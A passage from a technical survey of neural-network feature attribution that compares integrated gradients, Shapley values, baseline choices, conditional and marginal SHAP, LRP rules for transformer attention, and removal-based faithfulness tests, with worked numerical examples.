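| LRP, gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | (1, 0) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| LRP, gamma rule, γ = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| LRP, positive-only rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
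| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Deep SHAP with Rescale | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley value, or Kernel SHAP with all subsets | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The attributions in every row satisfy completeness, so completeness cannot be used to choose between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The gamma and positive-only rules violate implementation invariance, but integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy it, so it cannot be used to choose between those two methods.

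The two sides define symmetry differently, so it cannot settle the matter. The Shapley value depends only on the four outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, which do not distinguish x1 from x2, so symmetry requires equal scores. For integrated gradients, symmetry applies only when the two features have equal values, and here they are 1 and 3. The method also uses the outputs between the baseline and the input, where x1 is always the smaller number. Choosing between the two definitions means deciding whether a feature can be partly present or only present or absent, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

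Sundararajan and Najmi show which further axioms separate Baseline Shapley from integrated gradients. Both satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry for features with equal values, and independence from the units of measurement. Under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies these four axioms and demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its score. Integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies the four axioms and proportionality, the requirement from the earlier theorems about functions of the features' sum.

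Each method violates an axiom that the other satisfies. If x1 rises from 1 to 2 in the min example, its integrated gradients score rises from 1 to 2. If x1 then rises to 4, x2 becomes the smaller number and gets all the credit, so the score of x1 drops to 0 even though raising x1 never lowers the output. Shapley values avoid this drop but violate proportionality. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

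Sundararajan and Najmi do not find either reading of min obviously better. Demand monotonicity may seem the more natural requirement, since a feature that helps more should not get less credit. But someone who prefers (1, 0) can reply that x1 should lose its credit once x2 limits the output.

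## Choosing what counts as an absent feature

An attribution compares a prediction with the output for another input, called the baseline, which the user chooses in most methods. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice matters, using the product x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, because only x2 differs between the baseline and the input. Both answers are correct. The first divides up the effect of raising both features from 0, and the second gives the effect of raising x2 when x1 is already 1.

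Users of gradient × input and LRP do not choose a baseline, but the scores still depend on one. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) call it an implicit baseline in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a simple example of chaos. In the system's original units, gradient × input explains the forecast relative to an input of all zeros, a state the system never visits. If one subtracts each variable's average before training, zero represents the average state, so the scores are relative to that state instead, even if nobody meant to change the baseline.

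### Why black pixels score zero

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel scores 0 against a black baseline, however strongly the network responds to it. DeepLIFT and Baseline Shapley also give it a score of 0.

For example, suppose a model has two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and outputs (1 − x1) + x2. It responds equally to darkness in one pixel and brightness in the other. If x1 is black and x2 is white, the output is 2, and integrated gradients gives these scores:

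| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x1 (black) | Score of x2 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same effect in photographs. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale", and a baseline of any other single colour gives no credit to pixels of that colour. In the article's medical example, a baseline of all zeros would give a blood sugar level of 0 a score of 0, even though that level would be fatal.

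Whether this is a fault depends on what black means in the data. If black is just empty background, the user should want a score of 0. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a black image as a common baseline for retinal photographs, but an unsuitable one for skin photographs, where black is a strong sign of melanoma.

### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

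Researchers have tried several alternatives for images:

| Baseline | What the scores measure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black or the average colour | Difference from that colour | Pixels of that colour score 0 |
| The most different image possible | Difference from the opposite extreme of each pixel | The baseline still carries a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy | Detail that the blur removes | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score little |
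| Random noise | Difference from random colours | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| Many training images, with the scores averaged | Difference from other images in the data | Takes more computation |

Some of these don't carry over to other data. Blurring, for instance, requires features to have neighbours, and *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) points out that the columns of a table may not have any. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that random noise and the black image are both so unlike the training data that comparing an input with them may mean little.

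Averaging over training images is called expected gradients. Each of k samples uses a random training image x′⁽ʲ⁾ and a random position αⱼ on the line from that image to the input:

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) × ∂F(x′⁽ʲ⁾ + αⱼ(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾))/∂xᵢ

A black pixel can now get a nonzero score, because most training images have some other colour in that position. But in a linear model, the averaged score is the weight times the difference between the pixel and its average value, so a pixel of exactly average brightness still scores 0. The user also still has to choose which images to average over. The other remedies that *FRInGe* lists, such as constructing a set of baselines or weighting the candidates, require similar choices.

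Experiments have not found a best baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-scored pixels. Training images and uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favoured baselines resembling its replacement pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirms that the replacement value in such tests can change which method scores best.

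*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs with DiffID, a faithfulness score on which higher is better. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score for integrated gradients, which was 0.16 with black, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy. The score for the paper's variant, which follows a different path, varied much less, from 0.31 to 0.35. With the black and blurred baselines the variant came first, but with the average colour it scored slightly below a competing method.

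Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, agree that researchers pay too little attention to baselines, but they think the all-black image is the right choice. They compare using it to measuring a car's speed against the stationary road. People and models both work from pixel values, they argue, whose natural starting point is 0. This seems to give too much weight to how a file stores colour. Zero means black in one encoding and average brightness in another, and neither brightness level shows that a dark lesion is absent.

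Another approach is to compare the results from more than one baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) did this for a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. It used a zero baseline to represent no signal, and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data to represent a signal without its usual patterns over time. If the same electrodes score high against both, the finding does not depend on which of the two baselines is used.

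### Two value functions for SHAP

For SHAP, the corresponding choice is the value function, and there are two main options:

- The conditional value function fills in the missing features as the known ones suggest: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The marginal value function fills them in from the background distribution without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

For example, if the only known feature is a height of two metres, the conditional version fills in weights from very tall people, while the marginal version fills in weights from everyone. Some papers call the conditional version observational and the marginal version interventional. The two versions give the same scores if the features are independent, so Lundberg and Lee could define SHAP with the conditional version and approximate it with the marginal one.

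Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a duplicated feature. Suppose that x1 is 0 or 1 with equal chance, x2 always equals x1, and the model outputs x1 and ignores x2. At the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
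| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x2 alone is known. Under the conditional version, x1 must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. The marginal version still fills in x1 as 0 half the time, so the expected output is 0.5.

Under the conditional version, whichever feature is added first raises the expected output by 0.5, and the other adds nothing, so each feature gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Under the marginal version, x1 adds 0.5 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0). Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between the model's output, which is 1, and its average output.

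Even the marginal version leaves a choice about how to fill in several missing features. One can copy them all from the same background example, which preserves the relationships among them, or draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice can change the sum of the scores. For x1 × x2 with the same duplicated features, the average output is 0.5 if both values come from one example and 0.25 if they come from separate ones. The scores at (1, 1) add up to the output there, which is 1, minus this average, so their sum is 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

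### True to the model or true to the data

In the duplicated-feature example, there is a case for giving x2 no credit, because the model never uses it, and a case for giving it some, because the model's output can be predicted exactly from x2. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal version is true to the model, the conditional version is true to the data, and the right choice depends on the application.

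Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are related in the world. If we observe that x2 is 1, we know that x1 is also 1, but setting x2 to 1 inside the program does not change x1. An explanation of the program should describe what happens when someone sets an input, as the marginal version does. On this view, the quantity Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation is the correct one, and estimating the conditional version more accurately makes SHAP worse.

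Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores and still satisfy the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, not to the model itself. In this example, the conditional value function depends on x2, since learning x2 raises it from 0.5 to 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They point out that this could mislead someone who is checking whether a model uses a feature it should not.

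The conditional version is also hard to estimate from data. The simplest estimate averages the outputs for all training examples that share the known values. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, knowing any one of them leaves only that patient to average over. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so every feature has the same score when averaged over all orders. Even tiny random noise in the data can cause this. Counting similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

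Experiments also provide weaker evidence for using the marginal version to explain a model than they seem to. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on loan data and changed up to ten of each applicant's highest-scored features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they chose the features by marginal score. But in a linear model, the marginal score is the change in the model's log-odds from setting a feature to its average, so this version was bound to do well. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, because they treat the marginal score for a linear model, weight × (value − average), as the correct answer.

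The case for the conditional version is strongest when people want to learn about the world rather than about the model. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional scores ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because they also gave weight to genes that the model left out but that carried the same information as genes it used. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want to include these.

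But marginal scores recovered the genes about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. The Elastic Net took seconds to train, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours, so here it seems better to change the model than the attribution method.

The conditional version can also reveal proxies, features that stand in for others. Chen and colleagues trained a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional version still gave it credit because it was correlated with the inputs. If the missing feature were race, this could show that the model was using race indirectly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this behaviour misleading in a fairness check, but another auditor may be looking for it. The marginal version is appropriate for checking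 whether the model uses a feature directly, and the conditional version for checking whether the inputs carry information about it.

Chen and colleagues mention simply measuring correlations as another way to look for proxies. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, instead trains a second model to predict a person's group from the Shapley values of a decision. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently, even if their overall outcomes are equal.

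The marginal version seems the better default for explaining a particular model's decision, because faithfulness concerns what drives the model's output, and a feature the model doesn't use does not drive it.

### Inputs that never occur

A serious drawback of the marginal version is that it can run the model on impossible combinations of features. In the duplicated-feature example, it uses the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), although x1 and x2 are always equal. *shapr* (2025) argues that a model's output has little practical relevance for combinations like these, which were absent from its training data.

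Changing the example's model from x1 to 101x1 − 100x2 doesn't change its output on any real input, because the two features are always equal in the data. But at (1, 1), the marginal scores become 101 × 0.5 = 50.5 for x1 and −100 × 0.5 = −50 for x2, even though the model outputs only 0 or 1 on real data. The conditional scores are still (0.25, 0.25), because they depend only on inputs that occur.

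*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes this as putting too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. Supporters of the marginal version can reply that the algebra matters because if a faulty sensor reported x2 as 0 while x1 was 1, the output would jump to 101, and only the marginal scores reveal this. This helps an engineer who is testing the model, but probably not someone who wants to understand a routine prediction.

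Other methods also create unrealistic inputs, to different degrees. Baseline Shapley with a black baseline creates patchworks of black and original pixels. Integrated gradients creates dimmer versions of the whole photograph, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider more realistic. But Higgs and colleagues warn that even a line between two possible weather states can pass through states with no physical meaning.

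The conditional version avoids impossible inputs in principle, but computing it requires knowing how the features depend on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this dependence is usually unknown, so users have to estimate it. A poor estimate can bring back unrealistic combinations.

Researchers still differ on which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard and sets aside the marginal one. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability. But Sarpong and Commey describe the marginal version as Kernel SHAP's default. The "SHAP values" reported in two papers may therefore be different quantities.

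### Asking a definite question

Higgs and colleagues see an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear what question the researcher is asking. In weather forecasting, a researcher can compare a forecast with the average for that date to learn why it is unusual for the time of year, or with another forecast to learn why the two disagree. A feature could matter a great deal in one comparison and not at all in the other, so a heatmap is hard to interpret without its baseline.

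Using the same baseline can also reduce disagreement between methods. On the Lorenz-63 forecasts, integrated gradients and SHAP gave similar scores when both used the average state as the baseline. They differed more from gradient × input and LRP, which use implicit baselines. Methods can still disagree with a shared baseline. For example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit for min(x1, x2) differently when both start from (0, 0).

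Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. For SHAP, a useful report would include the value function and background distribution, because "income contributed 0.3" means little without them. Others can check a more specific claim, such as "income accounts for 0.3 of the difference between this applicant's score and the average score of approved applicants."

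The choice of baseline can depend partly on who needs the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of 0 and all the credit goes to features that the applicant can change. The same arithmetic hid the black parts of the whale, but here the zero is deliberate. The applicant has to know about that choice, or they may take the score as evidence that the model ignores age.

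## Attribution in transformers and language models

Explaining a language model requires choosing an output as well as a baseline. These models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, adds one of the tokens with the highest logits to the text, and repeats the process. A 200-token answer therefore comes from 200 predictions. An attribution explains one of them, and its features are all the tokens that came before it, including those the model wrote.

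Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through a step called attention. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get a score for each, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for that token is the average of the values under those weights:

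Z = QKᵀ/√d,  A = softmax(Z),  O = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, Z holds the scores, and A holds the attention weights.

The basic propagation rules do not cover attention. In an ordinary layer, each contribution is an activation times a fixed weight, so a rule can assign all the credit to the activation. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values, so a rule has to divide the credit between two factors that both depend on the input. The softmax complicates this further because raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the other tokens.

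Attention weights alone are not an attribution, because they cover only one step of the computation and are the same whichever output one wants to explain, as Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Two extensions of LRP differ in how they handle attention. CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022) treats the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) splits relevance equally between two multiplied factors and has its own rule for the softmax.

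For example, suppose a layer puts a weight of 0.8 on the token "film", whose value is 5, and 0.2 on "great", whose value is 10. The output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, and its relevance is also 6. CP-LRP assigns 4 to the value of "film", 2 to the value of "great", and nothing to the queries and keys.

AttnLRP halves each of these amounts. The values get 2 and 1, and the attention weights also get 2 and 1. The relevance of the weights then goes back through the softmax to the scores:

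R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ × [R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × Σⱼ R(Aⱼ)]

Scores of 1.386 for "film" and 0 for "great" produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The score for "film" then gets a relevance of 1.386 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55, and the score for "great" gets 0. The negative value makes sense because more attention to "film" would pull the output from 6 towards 5, an effect that CP-LRP cannot show.

However, the softmax rule does not conserve relevance. The attention weights received 3 but passed −0.55 to the scores, so the layer passes on a total of 2.45 instead of 6. The softmax absorbs the rest, much as a bias does, because it produces equal weights even when every score is 0. AttnLRP's token scores therefore don't necessarily add up to the logit.

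### The order of multiplication

AttnLRP also fails implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP splits the relevance of 24 equally between the 6 and the 4, then splits the 6's share equally between the 2 and the 3, so the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

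Deep SHAP divided the credit for three multiplied features in the same order-dependent way. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each factor a credit of 8 in either order.

You and colleagues then trained a small attention network on handwritten digits. They left out the softmax so that (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) would be the same function, and ran the same weights in both orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. The proof is sound, but the experiment does not show how much the problem matters in a real language model.

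### Results on BERT

The same paper compares the two rules on BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training it to judge whether film reviews are positive. The reviews come from two datasets, SST, which has single sentences, and IMDB, which has whole reviews. The first measure is how well each rule's scores correlate with leave-one-out scores, which You and colleagues obtained by masking each token in turn and recording the change in the logit. The second is the difference between the results of removing tokens from lowest score to highest and from highest to lowest, so higher is better.

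| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together.

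CP-LRP matches leave-one-out much better on the short sentences but hardly better on the long reviews. In these results, AttnLRP is ahead on insertion and deletion metrics only on SST, and by a small margin, although the paper's introduction describes it as ahead on those metrics.

A high correlation with leave-one-out is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", removing either one may barely change the output, just as removing one input did in the saturation example. In the product above, leave-one-out gives each factor 24, for a total of 72. Leave-one-out also got lower removal scores than both versions of LRP, even though You and colleagues use it as their reference. Their results show only that CP-LRP better predicts the effect of removing one token from a short sentence.

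One study traces much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the softmax rule. Bypassing that rule helped most in the middle and late layers. Several of these layers spread attention almost evenly across tokens, which may just be the softmax's default rather than a sign that every token mattered.

### Why this token and not that one

Much of what raises one token's logit also raises the logits of other tokens. Contrastive attribution removes this shared part by explaining the difference between two logits:

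Δ = logit of the token the model wrote − logit of an alternative

Tokens with positive scores then favoured what the model wrote, and those with negative scores favoured the alternative. For a similar purpose, DeepLIFT subtracts a feature's average contribution across classes when there are several.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method with AttnLRP to study language models' mistakes. In one example, a user asks for a Japanese itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The researchers compared the comma with the alternative "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have a clearly negative score, since it is a reason not to write a comma. It had such a score in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

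The study began with 926 failures on four benchmarks, but only a minority gave a usable pair of tokens:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent, with long inputs | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Four language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would lead the model to a correct answer, but found none for about two thirds of the IFEval and GAIA2 failures. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token more than 2.7 times as likely.

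On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmaps showed what had gone wrong in most of the usable cases. Most often, a token that should have mattered had too little relevance. About a fifth of the failures on these benchmarks were usable, so the heatmaps explained at most about that share of all failures.

The researchers could not explain many of the MATH failures even after tracing relevance from layer to layer. In one, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is approximately 1.4 and then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. An arithmetic slip like this is hard to explain by any word in the prompt.

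"Explained" here means that two annotators judged that a heatmap made sense of the error. Before discussing their categories, they agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of the coding cases. Their judgments partly measure plausibility, because they knew which words should have mattered.

Tan and colleagues obtained better evidence of faithfulness from a masking test on 60 failures, in which they masked the highest-scored tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. The difference between the two versions of LRP is small, and a model that no longer prefers one wrong token may still answer incorrectly.

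The heatmaps also leave out some of the relevance. The marker that opens the text and other special tokens often get disproportionately large scores, so the researchers excluded them when scaling the colours. In one MATH case, nearly all of the preference for the wrong token came from internal biases, above all the opening marker, rather than from the reasoning in the prompt. A reader can do little with that information, even if it is accurate.

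Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the same IFEval failures. In the cases the larger models corrected, the scores for the instruction, the question and the text written so far all became negative. They take this as evidence that larger models genuinely improve instead of relying on superficial cues. But correcting a failure makes the logit difference negative, so the scores would tend to become more negative whatever the reason for the improvement.

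Attribution can also guide changes to a model's computation. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, applied AttnLRP to models that answer questions about pictures and sounds. The image or audio tokens tended to have less relevance when answers were wrong, so Allouche and Keshet adjusted the keys and values at each step to raise the relevance of those tokens. On yes-or-no questions about the contents of photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The scores were useful for steering the model, but this does not show that the original heatmaps were accurate token by token.

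### The cost in large models

Explaining every token of a 200-token answer takes 200 backward passes with LRP, and 100,000 with integrated gradients using the 500 points mentioned earlier for some language models.

SHAP is harder still to compute, even with sampling. GAIA2 inputs in Tan and colleagues' study average 12,374 tokens, so adding the tokens one at a time in a single random order takes about that many runs of the model. The OddSHAP experiments used roughly 100 runs per feature, which would come to about 1.2 million runs for an input of this length. Grouping tokens into sentences or paragraphs reduces the number of runs, as grouping pixels does for photographs.

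Memory limits the gradient-based methods more than SHAP. Gradient-based methods run a backward pass, which requires storing the forward pass's activations for every layer and token. SHAP needs only forward passes. Integrated gradients can process its points one at a time in the memory of a single pass, or process several together to save time but use more memory. Tan and colleagues measured this trade-off when they traced relevance between layers of Qwen3-0.6B on an input of 1,508 tokens. Handling 16 targets at a time instead of one cut the time from 6.2 to 3.5 seconds but raised memory use from 89 to 1,290 megabytes.

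LRP takes little compute to run but more work to set up, because its software usually needs special code for each type of model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) address this in *Always Keep Your Promises* by writing rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that make up most networks. These rules covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 models.

For addition, they propose dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. This is convenient, but Bach and colleagues had constructed the same rule to show that a correct total is not enough for a good rule.

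### Scoring the parts of a network

Some researchers want scores for a network's internal components as well as its input tokens. These components include neurons and attention heads, the separate units of attention within a layer. The most direct method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation and reruns the model, so it needs a separate run for every component.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method than activation patching. It takes the direction in the last layer that raises the chosen token's logit and passes it backwards through the network, with activations frozen at their values from the forward pass, to get a direction for each layer and token. A component scores highly if its output points strongly in the direction for its layer and token. On questions about a passage, the method took 129 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B,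 while activation patching took 5,371.

The two methods mostly agreed on which attention heads mattered. On a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence, the methods shared 70% of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all 1,024 heads was only 0.39. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to the roughly 900 heads that had almost no effect and whose order was mostly noise.

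They also masked input tokens to compare their method with others. Average attention weights did almost as well when the answer lay in one part of a passage, scoring 72.4 against 74.8. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, attention weights scored 11.5 against 30.2. Attention weights can therefore find the right part of a passage without being a reliable attribution. The main comparisons leave out AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the most similar methods, so they do not show an improvement over either.

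Still, one of the experiments bears on the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Layer-wise Target Propagation has a setting for what share of the signal goes through the values, with the rest going through the queries and keys. Sending everything through the values corresponds to CP-LRP, and the default of half corresponds to AttnLRP's equal split. On factual sentences, the scores for input tokens were most faithful when 50% to 70% went through the values and similar paths in other layers. The scores for internal components were most faithful at about 20%, so there may be no split that is best for both.

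*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for each component through training, starting from 0. Each training step takes a prompt, a second prompt with a different correct answer, and a random number k. The method mostly keeps the activations of the k highest-scored components and blends the others towards their activations on the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to make the model more likely to keep its original answer. Because k varies, training produces a single ranking from which one can take the top 10 components or the top 1,000.

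This avoids testing every subset of components. Arora and colleagues also prove that after one step of a simple form of training, the expected scores are a version of integrated gradients, so later steps can be seen as correcting that estimate. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

A partial network scores 1 on the benchmark when it prefers the right answer as strongly as the full network does, and above 1 when its preference is stronger. A score of 5.6 therefore does not mean that the selected components reproduce the model unusually well. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a second measure, based on how often the partial network still prefers the original answer. The method also ranks components for a whole task, so unlike the four founding methods, it does not explain individual predictions.

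### Choosing the rule by testing it

Given these results, a sensible way to choose between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is to test both on the model in question. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this for transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They removed genes from the highest score down and from the lowest score up, and compared how the model's output changed. Higher scores are better, and they are comparable only within a column:

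| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

They used AttnLRP for Pythia and scGPT and CP-LRP's rule for Gemma2. Choosing a rule by its score is better than choosing it by the look of the heatmaps, although the winning score is then no longer an independent test of the chosen method. The choice may not matter much. In a related model that predicts how cells respond to changes in a gene, swapping one attention rule for the other left the rankings almost the same, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946.

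The resulting scores ranked known marker genes, which biologists use to identify cell types, far higher than a ranking by gene activity did. For the finer cell types, the scores matched the marker genes better when the prediction was correct. But the Pythia and Gemma2 models read each cell as a list of genes from most to least active, and relevance was concentrated near the start of the list. A gene there could score highly because it is informative or because it comes early, and the heatmap alone cannot show which.

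## Testing faithfulness by removing features

The most common test of faithfulness removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls. If those features drove the prediction, the output should fall quickly. The comparison between AttnLRP and CP-LRP used this kind of test, as did several others in earlier sections. But researchers have not agreed on how to run it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 types, and found no standard procedure.

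### From flipped pixels to a single score

Bach and colleagues inverted the pixels of handwritten digits one at a time. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the idea to colour photographs. They divided each picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the squares by score. Starting with the highest-scoring square, they replaced each one with random colours and recorded the network's output for the class it had originally chosen. After 100 squares, they had replaced 15.7% of the picture.

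Plotting the output against the number of squares removed gives a curve. To turn the curve into one number, they averaged the drop in output over all the steps:

score = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [F(x) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k removals and L is the total number of removals. Suppose the output starts at 10 and falls to 6, 3 and 2 with one heatmap, and to 9, 7 and 2 with another. The average drop is (0 + 4 + 7 + 8)/4 = 4.75 for the first and (0 + 1 + 3 + 8)/4 = 3 for the second. Both end at the same output, but the first heatmap ranked the important squares higher.

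On 5,040 pictures from each of three collections, LRP had the highest scores. The absolute gradient had the lowest, and on one collection it did worse than removing squares in random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that this happened because the network's gradients were unreliable on these pictures, as it had been trained on a different collection.

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two versions of this test that most image researchers now use. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, so a smaller area is better. The insertion score is the same area measured as pixels are added to an empty picture, highest-scored first, so a larger area is better. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), concentrated heatmaps do better on deletion, while spread-out ones do better on insertion because they bring in secondary evidence sooner.

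For text, the usual measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer:

comprehensiveness = F(all words) − F(all words except the highlighted ones)

sufficiency = F(all words) − F(highlighted words only)

A faithful set of highlights should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive, and the highlights are "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the probability is 72% when the input contains only those two words, the sufficiency is 0.06. If it is 60% when they are removed, the comprehensiveness is 0.18.

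### The damaged-input objection

Replacing a hundred squares of a photograph with coloured noise may lower a network's output because the picture looks unlike the whole photographs it was trained on, rather than because the evidence is gone. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer axioms to experiments.

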